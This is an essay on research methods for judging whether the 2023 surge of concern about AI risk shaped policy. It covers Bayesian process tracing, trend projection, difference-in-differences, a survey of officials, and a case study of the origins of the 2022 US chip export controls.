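The same clue can fall into different categories depending on what we assume. One suspect in the story is a timid man, and the killer struck a savage blow. He fails a hoop test if timid men never strike such a blow, but if they seldom do, his timidity is only a straw in the wind. A ministry file that never mentions the letter is very damaging to the campaigners' claim if officials there always record where a proposal came from, but the omission hardly matters if they rarely do.

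Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. For example, if women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala, female literacy and life expectancy should be fairly high there. India as a whole did badly on both in the study he uses, so Kerala's good figures were unusual and gave the claim real support. The absence of a reporting clause from early drafts is a much easier test to pass, because very few bills anywhere contained one before 2023. The lack of a smoking gun can also count heavily against a claim if smoking guns are common. If ministers nearly always thank the groups whose ideas they adopt, and never thank anyone else, a group that received no thanks probably had none of its ideas adopted.

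Mahoney also shows how to test a causal link by splitting it into steps that are easier to check. Suppose the clause would not exist without a memo that one adviser wrote in April, and the adviser would not have written the memo without reading the letter. Then the clause would not exist without the letter.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

In an addendum of 2019, Collier described his scheme as an initial framing and recommended two later improvements. One was to use Bayesian tools, which replace the yes-or-no questions behind the four tests with matters of degree. Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, gives the amount by which evidence should change our confidence in a claim:

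odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose we start out 50 percent confident, or at odds of 1 to 1, that the letter put the clause in the invented bill. The minister's adviser then tells a newspaper that it did. We judge that there is a 60 percent chance the adviser would say this if it were true, and a 10 percent chance if it were false. The statement is therefore six times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 6 to 1 and our confidence rises to about 86 percent.

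We can start again from 50 percent with different evidence: the full minutes of the drafting meetings, which do not mention the letter. If the letter led to the clause, the probability that the minutes would mention it is 0.95. If it did not, the probability is still 0.5, because the letter was so widely discussed that spring. The chance of finding no mention is therefore 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The odds fall to 1 to 10, and our confidence in the claim falls to about 9 percent.

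If we had both the adviser's remark and the silent minutes, the odds that the claim is true would be 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 38 percent. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one wouldn't help us predict the other.

Ignoring that condition can make a researcher far too confident. Suppose three newspapers report the adviser's remark. A researcher who treats the reports as independent will multiply the odds by six three times, get 216 to 1, and conclude that the claim is over 99 percent likely. If all three are reporting the same interview, the probability is still about 86 percent. A researcher should trace each article to its source before counting it.

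The table shows how each of the four tests might look in this form, again starting from 50 percent and using invented numbers.

| Test | Chance of trace if claim is true | Chance of trace if claim is false | Confidence if trace found | Confidence if trace missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |
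| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

No result takes our confidence in the claim to 0 or 100 percent, because witnesses can lie and clerks can leave things out. Mahoney also notes that weak evidence can add up. Five independent straws of the strength shown here, all favouring the claim, would raise our confidence from 50 to about 88 percent. The researcher must also count the straws that point the other way.

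The starting figure is a judgement, and people will disagree about it, but strong evidence can bring their estimates close together. The adviser's remark would move a sceptic from 20 to 60 percent and a believer from 80 to 96 percent. One more independent piece of equally strong evidence would move them to 90 and 99 percent.

The numbers in this approach are guesses, and critics complain that it makes them look precise. But someone who writes that an interview "strongly suggests" the letter had influence has made similar guesses without stating them. Writing the guesses down also makes it harder to skip asking how likely the evidence would have been if the claim were false.

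#### When missing evidence matters

A missing trace counts against a claim only to the extent that we expected to find it. Bennett and Checkel give the example of Iraq after the 2003 invasion. American forces searched for weapons of mass destruction for many months and questioned officials who would have known about them. A large weapons programme would have left buildings and paperwork, so nearly all observers concluded that the weapons did not exist.

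A private phone call between a campaigner and a minister leaves almost no evidence. Suppose we had a 10 percent chance of learning about such a call if it led to the clause, and a 2 percent chance if it didn't. Hearing nothing then lowers our confidence that a call led to the clause only from 50 to 48 percent.

Sometimes the evidence exists but is still secret. British cabinet papers from 2023, for example, will normally stay closed until the 2040s. Bennett and Checkel suggest predicting what such records will contain. Checkel did this in research on how officials in international organisations influence one another, and minutes released later confirmed his predictions. A confirmed prediction is more convincing than an explanation fitted to the records afterwards.

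### Rivals that can both be right

Collier also recommended a better account of how explanations relate to each other. People often treat evidence for one cause as evidence against another, which is reasonable only if the two can't both be right. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are extremely rare in social science. Two causes may contribute separately or work together to produce the outcome. Zaks re-examined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan. Once she allowed for such relationships, the same evidence could lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions.

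One way to deal with this is to list the possible combinations. For the invented clause, we might start by giving a 25 percent probability to each of four possibilities: neither ChatGPT nor the letter mattered, only ChatGPT did, only the letter did, or both did. We then find an email in which the official who drafted the clause gives the letter as the reason. Suppose the chance of such an email is 0.05 if the letter did not matter, 0.5 if only the letter did, and 0.4 if both did. The probabilities of the four possibilities, in the same order, are then 5, 5, 50 and 40 percent.

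The email raised the probability that the letter mattered from 50 to 90 percent, but lowered the probability that ChatGPT mattered only from 50 to 45 percent. If we had assumed at the start that exactly one of them was responsible, the same email would have lowered the probability for ChatGPT from 50 to 9 percent, and almost all of that drop would have come from the assumption.

### Whether traces can show causation

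Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, discusses a more basic objection that Runhardt and Clarke raised in earlier work. Traces can show that a series of events happened, but it is less clear how they could show that one event caused the next. Runhardt's example is a study of the Second Chechen War. Foreign fighters arrived, schools and training camps followed, and then insurgents began to use tactics such as suicide bombing. In Runhardt's view, this sequence doesn't establish that the camps caused the bombings. Establishing that would require evidence, perhaps from similar wars, of what happens when foreign fighters stay away.

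Wang replies that similar enough cases are hard to find, and that the details of an outcome can be evidence of its cause. For example, if the Great Recession helped populist parties in Europe, those parties should have done best in the regions it hit hardest. The timing of an outcome can also be evidence of its cause.

By this reasoning, if the open letter caused a clause, that clause should cover the dangers and models the letter discussed, and should enter the text soon after the letter appeared. A rule about catastrophic misuse of the largest models would fit the letter better than it fits general excitement about chatbots, which might be more likely to produce rules on cheating or copyright. But people who were already worried about AI risk also wanted rules on catastrophic misuse, so the clause's subject alone can't separate the letter's effect from theirs. Wang calls the method a partial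 solution, and it depends on background knowledge of what each cause tends to produce.

### Ranking the sources

The best sources are usually documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, and for some purpose other than explaining themselves to historians. For most questions about a policy's origins, a sensible ranking from strongest to weakest is successive drafts of the policy, dated internal papers, replies to public consultations, lobbying registers, press reports from the time, and later interviews.

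Successive drafts show roughly when a provision entered the text, often to within a few weeks. They seldom give the reason for it, which is more likely to appear in emails, minutes and briefing notes. Bennett and Checkel point out that people's private explanations of their actions can be good evidence of their motives. Even internal papers need some caution, because officials know a court or a journalist may read them one day, and governments choose which to release.

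Consultation replies are named and dated, so a researcher can compare what each group requested with the next draft. A match is strong evidence that the group influenced the draft only if the wording is distinctive and does not appear in any earlier document. Otherwise, the group and the officials may both have copied an earlier text.

Lobbying registers list who lobbied and sometimes on which bill, but rarely what they asked for. Dür noted in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) that American lobbyists had to register by law while European ones did not, and that EU registers missed lobbying through national channels. The EU has since tightened its rules, but its register still omits much lobbying of national ministries.

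Journalists who reported on a bill as it developed wrote without hindsight, because they did not know whether it would pass, but their sources often had an interest in the result. Later interviews suffer from both self-interest and hindsight. Dür still values them because an interviewer can ask challenging questions and learn things that no document contains. But researchers tend to interview whoever is easiest to reach, and in Brussels that often means European Commission officials with a stake in one version of events.

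This order has exceptions. If a campaigner admits that the clause was already in the draft when she first called the ministry, her testimony is stronger evidence than most memos, because she had strong reason to say the opposite.

### How testimony goes wrong

Campaigners have to persuade members and donors that their work achieves something, so they tend to claim credit. Suppose a group would claim credit for a clause with probability 0.9 if it deserved the credit and 0.8 if it didn't. Hearing the claim should raise our confidence that the group deserves it only from 50 to about 53 percent.

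Campaigners' opponents may have reasons to agree that the campaigners were influential. Dür notes that people sometimes exaggerate a rival's influence to provoke a public backlash. A company that dislikes a safety law would rather blame a well-funded doomsday lobby than admit that voters wanted the law. So when both sides say the campaigners were powerful, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

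Groups also play down their own influence, sometimes to avoid prompting others to organise against them. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complained that they had little influence compared with business, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs.

Officials prefer to say that nobody influenced them. Dür quotes a research survey that contrasts interest groups' claims of impact with decision makers' "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Officials also have to give reasons that will hold up in court. If a statute lets a ministry act only to protect national security, the ministry will cite national security, whatever persuaded the minister. A rule's stated justification is therefore good evidence of which legal power the government used, but much weaker evidence of why it wanted the rule.

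People also make honest mistakes when they recall events. According to Dür, they forget, interpret the past using what they know now, and turn unconnected events into a story. An official who set up a small AI team in 2023 may remember it as the first step of a grand plan if it later became a famous institute, or remember having had doubts all along if it closed after a year. Interviewers can reduce these errors by asking people to check their calendars and old emails before answering.

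### Measuring lobbying influence

Dür describes three ways of measuring a group's influence. The most common in studies of the EU was process tracing, which follows a group from its aims, through its contacts with officials and their responses, to the final decision. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act of 1986. She relied on the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

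This method tends to underestimate influence, because the record has gaps and researchers may take a lack of evidence as proof that there was no influence. Groups can also influence policy without lobbying. For example, the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farmers' groups will react to a reform before it proposes one, so the farmers can influence the proposal without asking for anything.

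Tracing the process also gives researchers no agreed scale for measuring influence. In one case, a group of oil companies successfully opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The researcher still judged that the group was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks one could just as well call it highly influential, since it got what it wanted.

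A simpler method is to survey the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts about which groups had influence. Their answers are likely to take account of everything they know about, including private lobbying and public campaigns, but they measure reputation, which may be wrong. Experts may be thinking of one famous case or repeating what they have read. If newspapers describe a network of AI campaigners as powerful, experts surveyed later may call it powerful only because they read those reports.

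The third method is to compare what groups wanted with what they got. It can detect influence that nobody observed, and it works for many decisions. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) collected the positions of more than a thousand companies, associations and other non-state actors on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when there was little conflict between groups or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

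A group can get what it wants without having had any influence, for example because the government already agreed with it. It can also have had a lot of influence and still appear to have lost, if it prevented something worse. Stated positions are also an unreliable guide to what a group wants, since one that would be happy with a reporting duty may ask for a ban as a bargaining tactic.

The results also depend on what we measure success against. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, which is the situation that would continue if no new law passed. Suppose we score AI rules from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), and a country starts at 0. Companies want a 2, campaigners want a 10, and the law ends up at 5. If we look only at the result, the companies seem to have won, because 5 is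 closer to their position. If we also consider the starting point, the campaigners seem to have won, because the law moved the country five points towards what they wanted and left the companies one point further from their ideal than before. Few countries had rules specifically for powerful AI models before 2023, so this choice can easily reverse a verdict about who won.

Dür recommends combining methods, because tracing the process tends to underestimate influence and comparing preferences with results tends to overestimate it. In one existing procedure, researchers ask a group about its own influence, ask the other main participants about it, and check both answers against their own reconstruction. This takes longer, so researchers can cover fewer cases. Dür also offers no general rule for what to conclude if the methods disagree.

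## Using trends, surveys and comparisons

Process tracing examines one decision at a time. To estimate how much the surge changed AI policy in general, a researcher might instead count bills, speeches or officials who favour regulation, and compare the numbers before and after ChatGPT's release. Counting avoids some of the problems of testimony, because nobody has to remember why they did something. But a count from 2023 is evidence of the surge's effect only if we can estimate what the count would have been without the surge.

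### Projecting the earlier trend

In an interrupted time series, that estimate comes from the past. The researcher fits a trend to the observations from before an event, extends the trend beyond the event, and measures the gap:

effect = observed value − value projected from the earlier trend

This assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the count at the same time. The method works best with many observations. A hospital that has counted infections every month for five years can see how much the numbers normally vary and whether they rise in winter, so it has a good chance of noticing if a new hygiene rule makes a difference.

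Yearly counts of AI bills provide much less evidence. In an invented example, a group of legislatures introduced 10 AI bills in 2020, 20 in 2021, 40 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. How many of the 90 bills should we attribute to the surge?

| Trend fitted to 2020–2022 | Fit to those years | Projection for 2023 | Excess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills double every year | Exact | 80 | 10 |
| The yearly increase grows by 10 bills (10, 20, 30) | Exact | 70 | 20 |
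| Straight line | Within about 3 bills | 53 | 37 |

The best-fitting straight line rises by 15 bills a year, from about 38 in 2022 to 53 in 2023. Depending on the trend, the surge accounts for anywhere from 11 percent of 2023's bills, if the number was already doubling each year, to 41 percent, if it was following the straight line. Someone could therefore make the surge look trivial or important by choosing the trend that suits them.

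The gap between the two estimates grows with time. If the legislatures introduce 150 bills in 2024, that will be about 82 more than the straight line predicts but 10 fewer than the doubling trend does. The doubling trend would then imply that the surge reduced the number of bills.

Three observations are too few to show which trend is right. Doubling could happen for a while because legislators copy one another's bills, but it can't last because they have limited time. The best a researcher can do is choose several reasonable trends before looking at the 2023 count and report the whole range of estimates. If the count for 2023 had been 300, the excess would have been between 220 and 247, and the choice of trend would hardly have mattered.

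Counts of state bills have other weaknesses. Texas and a few other US states hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so we would expect more bills in 2023 than in 2022 even without a surge of concern about AI risk. Once AI is in the news, legislators also have a reason to put it in the title of a bill they would have called a data bill a year earlier. A bill to set up a study group counts as much as a bill to license developers. Counts of safety staff at AI companies also have limits, since they start only a few years before ChatGPT and from small numbers.

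### When the model does most of the work

King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, show that the problem with the bill counts is very common. In their simplest example, a straight line and a curve fit the same simulated data almost equally well. Their predictions are similar between the observed points but soon diverge widely beyond them. King and Zeng call this model dependence, meaning that the conclusion depends more on the researcher's choice of model than on the evidence.

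King and Zeng distinguish interpolation, which is estimating a value between observed ones, from extrapolation, which is estimating a value outside their range. Suppose we know how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. The amount for two is probably near those figures. The amount for four could be almost anything, because we have no observation beyond it to limit the estimate. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, their technical companion paper, proves that inferences depend more on the model the further they are from the data. The usual margins of error don't reflect this dependence, because researchers calculate them assuming the model is correct.

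When there are several characteristics to consider, King and Zeng ask whether the imagined case falls within the region that the real cases cover. For two characteristics, they compare the real cases to nails in a cork board with a rubber band stretched around them. Drawing conclusions about an imagined case requires interpolation if it falls inside the band and extrapolation if it falls outside.

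They applied this check to research on the effects of democracy, using data on 5,814 country-years (one country in one year). They imagined every autocracy as a full democracy and every full democracy as an autocracy. Only 28.4 percent of these counterfactuals were inside the region. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside it because some real autocracies resembled Poland in other ways, while Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside it because no real autocracy resembled Canada.

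An influential study of 124 civil wars by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis did even worse. It had estimated that the odds of building a lasting peace were 23 times as high with a large UN operation that included civilian work such as overseeing elections. There were only seven such operations, all in wars where the parties had signed a treaty, which was true of only about a fifth of the other wars. None of the counterfactuals fell inside the region. King and Zeng then changed the model slightly to let the UN's effect vary with the length of the war. The new model fitted the data about as well but had nearly opposite policy implications, because the UN's effect was now very small after short wars, where it had been largest in the original model. King and Zeng concluded only that these data could not show whether peacekeeping works.

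Estimating the surge's effect from yearly figures will also always require extrapolating to what would have happened without ChatGPT. Every year we have observed without a hugely popular chatbot was before 2023, when models were weaker and fewer people worked on AI policy. Estimating the effect in 2025 requires more extrapolation than estimating it in 2023.

King and Zeng also warn of post-treatment bias, which comes from controlling for consequences of the cause being studied. If we estimate ChatGPT's effect on legislation by comparing months with equal press coverage of AI, we remove most of the effect, because ChatGPT worked partly through the press. The warnings of 2023 are harder to handle, because ChatGPT prompted some of them but they also came from people who had been worried for years. If we ignore the warnings, we may credit ChatGPT with their effect, and if we control for them,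 we lose whatever ChatGPT did by prompting them. For such cases, King and Zeng suggest estimating the joint effect of the things that changed together, which here would be the whole surge.

### Looking for places the surge missed

Instead of projecting a trend, a researcher can look at somewhere the event didn't happen. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after. Employment per restaurant rose by about 0.6 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, so they estimated that the higher wage had added about 2.8 workers relative to what would have happened without it. This method is called difference-in-differences:

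effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be groups that would have changed by the same amount without the event. Critics of the New Jersey study disputed its data, and a critic could also ask whether Pennsylvania's restaurants were having a bad year for reasons that didn't affect New Jersey's.

If no single place is a good match, researchers can combine several, a method called synthetic control. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used it to study the anti-smoking programme that California began in 1989. They built a "synthetic California" from a weighted average of five other states, mostly Utah, Nevada and Montana, choosing the weights so that its cigarette sales before 1989 closely matched the real California's. They estimated the programme's effect from the gap between the two after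 it began. They left out states that had started large anti-smoking programmes or sharply raised tobacco taxes, because the treatment must not have reached the comparison states.

For ChatGPT, that rule would exclude nearly every country. OpenAI released it in most of the world on the same day, and governments that were slow to notice it could read about it in the foreign press. Even China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, was affected. Chinese companies hurried to release rivals, and in April 2023 the government published draft rules for generative AI. So, in the terms of the peacekeeping study, there are no similar countries without the treatment.

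Researchers can still compare countries that were more and less exposed to the surge, but this measures only the extra effect of greater exposure. Suppose the number of AI bills rises by 50 in a heavily exposed country and by 30 in a lightly exposed one. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 20. But if the number would have stayed level in both countries without the surge, the surge caused all 50 extra bills in the heavily exposed country and all 30 in the other.

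Researchers can also compare AI with other technologies that legislators were considering in the same year, since elections and recessions affect all of them. But legislators who spend more time on AI have less for other technologies, so the comparison overstates the surge's effect on AI policy. Other technologies also have shocks of their own. For example, FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, which makes cryptocurrency a poor match for AI.

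### A survey of officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can measure changes in opinion that haven't yet produced any bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of local policymakers in the United States. The first happened to take place shortly before ChatGPT's release, in the spring of 2022, and received 524 responses. The second received 504 in May and June 2023. The officials said what effects they expected AI to have on their communities and on the country, whether they supported regulating AI, and what they thought of specific policies.

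Support for regulating AI in general rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two waves. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large with samples of this size. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and more consistently, but Republicans moved towards majority support.

Support did not change significantly for any of the specific policies, which dealt with subjects such as data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and safety and fairness. The survey could have missed a modest shift, because even if both samples were random and everyone answered, a difference of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. But a rise as large as the one in general support would have been hard to miss.

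The results on perceived risk are less clear. Hatz and colleagues found that officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with benefits for innovation and infrastructure. In the main analysis, these expectations did not change significantly between the waves. Several changes became significant when the researchers replaced "don't know" answers with estimates based on the other data. Whether officials appear to have become more worried about particular harms therefore depends partly on how the researchers treat those answers. The share with a negative outlook on AI up to the year 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent, but the researchers did not formally test this change and present it only as a description of the two samples.

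The survey suggests that local officials became keener on regulation without becoming much keener on any particular rule. That would fit Kingdon's account, in which the proposals come from specialists, but the support is weak because local officials had little to do with writing the national measures of 2023.

The survey is also weak evidence about what caused the change. Hatz and colleagues drew a new sample for each of its two rounds instead of following the same people, so, as they acknowledge, it can't show that any individual changed their mind. A net rise of 18 points could mean that 18 percent of officials came to support regulation, or that 30 percent did while 12 percent turned against it.

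The two groups may also have differed to begin with. Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support regulation in both years. Support will be 56 percent in a sample that is 60 percent Republican and 60 percent in one that is half Republican, although nobody has changed their mind. With these invented numbers, party can't explain the whole rise, because the second sample would have to be only 15 percent Republican to reach 74 percent. Researchers can also adjust for party. Adjusting for interest in the subject is harder, and by mid-2023 an official who was anxious about AI may have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

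The survey had only one wave before ChatGPT, so its results can't show whether support was already rising. If it had been rising by ten points a year, the surge could account for only about eight of the 18 points. The researchers collected the second wave around the time of Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement, so the officials had been exposed to both the technology and the warnings. National polls at shorter intervals, and experiments that show warnings to randomly chosen people, are better suited to separating the effects of the two.

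### Comparisons that are still possible

The surge touched every country, but it did not affect everything equally. One useful comparison is between clauses of the same law, because the same parliament considers them under the same deadline. Suppose negotiators usually change 20 percent of the wording of each clause in a round of talks, but after ChatGPT's release they change 70 percent of the wording on general-purpose AI models and 25 percent of the rest. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 45 percentage points (50 minus 5), which a change of government or an upcoming election would not easily explain.

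The clauses compete for the negotiators' time. If the negotiators would have changed 35 percent of every clause had ChatGPT not distracted them, ChatGPT's effect on the general-purpose clauses was only 35 percentage points. A newer or vaguer clause might also have needed more rewriting anyway. To study the effect of the warnings separately, we could compare clauses on catastrophic misuse with clauses on labelling chatbot output, since anyone who has used a chatbot can see the point of a label even without hearing the warnings.

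Places also differed in their exposure to the warnings. People used ChatGPT in far more countries than campaigners could lobby, and many of the best-known warnings appeared first in English. If two legislatures had similar access to ChatGPT but campaigners worked in only one, a difference in their later bills might be due to the campaigners. However, campaigners choose places where they expect to succeed. California attracted them partly because the leading companies are there, which would have given its legislators a reason to take up AI anyway. The comparison can also estimate only the effect of additional lobbying, not the effect of warnings that reached both places, such as the extinction statement.

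Finally, researchers can compare the rules that ministries proposed in the sixteen weeks between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter of 22 March 2023 with those they proposed later. During those weeks, the technology was famous but the best-known warnings had not yet appeared. The comparison is imperfect because officials will have started work on some of the later rules before the letter.

Weekly counts of speeches or parliamentary questions would help here. They provide sixteen observations between ChatGPT and the letter, while yearly bill counts provide none, and the researcher has to project the trend only a week or two ahead. But the letter came eight days after GPT-4, so either could have caused a jump in late March. The extinction statement came eleven weeks after GPT-4, so their effects are easier to separate, though Altman had testified to the Senate only two weeks before the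 statement.

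## US chip export controls

The United States imposed its first broad controls on sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2023 surge can't have caused them. An early look at GPT-4 can't have caused them either, because President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before OpenAI finished training that model. The approval date comes from The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials.

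It is much harder to tell whether earlier concern about AI risk caused the controls. Several of their designers came from a think tank that a foundation had funded as part of its work on the dangers of advanced AI. But the US government also had plenty of reasons unrelated to those dangers for keeping advanced chips from China.

### What the controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, wrote the rule. It required a licence to sell China any chip that reached limits on both processing speed and communication speed. BIS would normally refuse the licence. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the limits as 300 trillion operations per second and 600 gigabytes per second exchanged with other chips. Companies train large AI models on thousands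 of linked chips, so the communication limit meant that the rule covered chips for data centres but not fast chips for games consoles.

BIS also restricted China's access to software for designing such chips, machines for making them, and components for those machines. Otherwise China could have replaced American chips with its own. To stop foreign companies from filling the gap, BIS used the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology.

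### From a foundation grant to the White House

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". By the third round of grants, CSET had received over $100 million in total. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

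At CSET, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control of chips and chipmaking machines. Congress had also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which recommended export controls on China in a 2021 report. Chris McGuire had led research at the commission, and Matheny had worked there too. By 2021 both had joined the Biden administration, as had Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan. Chhabra went to the National Security Council, where several former officials told The Wire China that he became a key architect of the controls.

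Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, interviewed more than ten former officials and experts for an August 2025 WIRED article. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), he traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Transformer takes this point from Webster, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. The Wire China named mostly the same people after its own interviews, though it may have spoken to some of the same sources.

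People with the right ideas were therefore in the right jobs at the right time. This had to be true if earlier concern about AI risk mattered, but it also had to be true if these officials were simply worried about the Chinese military. A think tank's staff don't necessarily make their proposals for the same reasons that its funder supports it. CSET focused on national security and hired people who had already worked in that field.

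Some of them might also have reached similar posts without the grant. Matheny, for example, had already been an assistant director of national intelligence. The grant more plausibly helped the group prepare proposals in advance. The group had published detailed ones by 2021, and officials with a problem to solve turned to a solution that already existed, as Kingdon would expect.

### Reasons that had nothing to do with AI risk

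The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls in its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, by stating that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and monitor its citizens without regard for their rights. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already linked China's surveillance cameras to high-performance computing in remarks the White House published in July 2021.

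Official justifications are weak evidence of motive, but BIS had documented these concerns long before CSET existed. In 2015, it restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing organisations because it believed they were involved in nuclear weapons work. It restricted exports to five more in 2019 and another seven in April 2021, again citing military uses.

The narrower restrictions had also failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best server chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres. One of these, the National University of Defense Technology, obtained the chips through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Under a policy it calls military-civil fusion, China tries to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. CSIS concluded that American officials had given up trying to separate military from civilian buyers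 and decided to stop selling to both. If so, their decision to ban sales to the whole country need not have depended on any view about where AI was heading.

The first Trump administration's actions also help explain the controls. In 2019 it blocked American exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but suppliers kept selling by shipping goods from outside the United States. In 2020 officials responded by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so that even the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needed permission to make Huawei's chips. They also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSET was only a few months old when the Huawei measures began. McGuire told The Wire China that Trump's officials had shown that there were legal tools for cutting China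 off.

Phenomenal World (2025) points instead to the pandemic, which disrupted shipping and made the Biden administration worry about America's dependence on foreign supply chains. That worry helps explain the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States. It is a weaker explanation for stopping Nvidia from selling to Chinese data centres, since blocking those sales does not secure America's own supply.

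Economic rivalry may have mattered more than officials admitted. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the controls were about commercial competition. He had no part in the 2022 decision, so this is an outsider's opinion. But four people who knew of Biden's instructions said he had told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, though he wanted the export controls themselves to be narrow.

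#### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the rule appeared, Sullivan explained the new approach at a Washington conference. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He also said the controls imposed on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as prevent harm.

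Sullivan did not mention danger from AI itself, but that is weak evidence about his views, because almost any official would have talked to that audience about China. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project had organised the event, and VOA reported that its stated purpose was to help America win a technological and economic competition.

A large lead in chips makes sense if AI will soon be transformative, or if chips are merely important for missiles. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (2025), Chhabra gave a reason that didn't involve AI. He said that the United States had not allowed the Soviet Union to stay only two generations behind during the Cold War. The more relaxed policy came later, when the United States had no comparable rival, and he thought China's military plans had made that policy obsolete.

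### What the designers believed about AI

In the same interview, Chhabra said that language model development had been "a big focus" of the controls in 2022. He said that nuclear modelling was the easiest justification for people to understand, but that it used too few chips for the controls to affect it much. His memory is open to doubt because he was speaking nearly three years after ChatGPT made language models famous, and by then he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports export controls.

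But he had said something similar before ChatGPT existed. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of a 30 September event, Chhabra named large language models as well as weapons development among the uses of the most advanced chips by other countries that worried the administration. The remark can't be hindsight, so it is probably the best single piece of public evidence that the designers cared about language models at the time. He didn't say what he feared the models would do.

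The technical limits support his account. BIS scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it was processing, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 4,992, just above the limit. Weapons simulations generally need 64-bit numbers, and at that precision the A100 performs about 19.5 trillion operations per second and scores only 1,248.

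AI training can use less precise arithmetic than nuclear modelling, so the limit fits AI training much better. A separate part of the rule addressed weapons modelling by restricting supplies to Chinese supercomputers. The scores don't show whether officials had chatbots, autonomous drones or something more powerful in mind, because all of these need similar chips.

Webster reported that some officials thought general AI, a system that could match people at most intellectual work, might be near. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* likewise credits a small White House team with acting early because it understood scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Anyone who accepted that finding in 2021 had a good reason to focus on controlling chips.

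Buchanan went further in March 2025, telling the journalist Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025) that the administration had been preparing for something that would arrive after it left office. He was describing all four years of the administration, though, and ChatGPT was public for more than two of them.

### Fear of China and fear of AI

An official who expects general AI soon might fear that China will build it first, or that nobody will be able to control it. An official worried about a Chinese lead would restrict China and help American developers go faster, while one worried about losing control of AI would probably want restrictions at home as well, such as compulsory safety tests.

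The October 2022 rule fits the fear that China would take the lead in AI. American laboratories could still buy as many chips as they could afford, and the rule did not require them to test anything or report their training runs. In his September speech, Sullivan also proposed a public computing facility that would make advanced AI available to any American researcher, which someone worried about losing control of the technology would be unlikely to prioritize.

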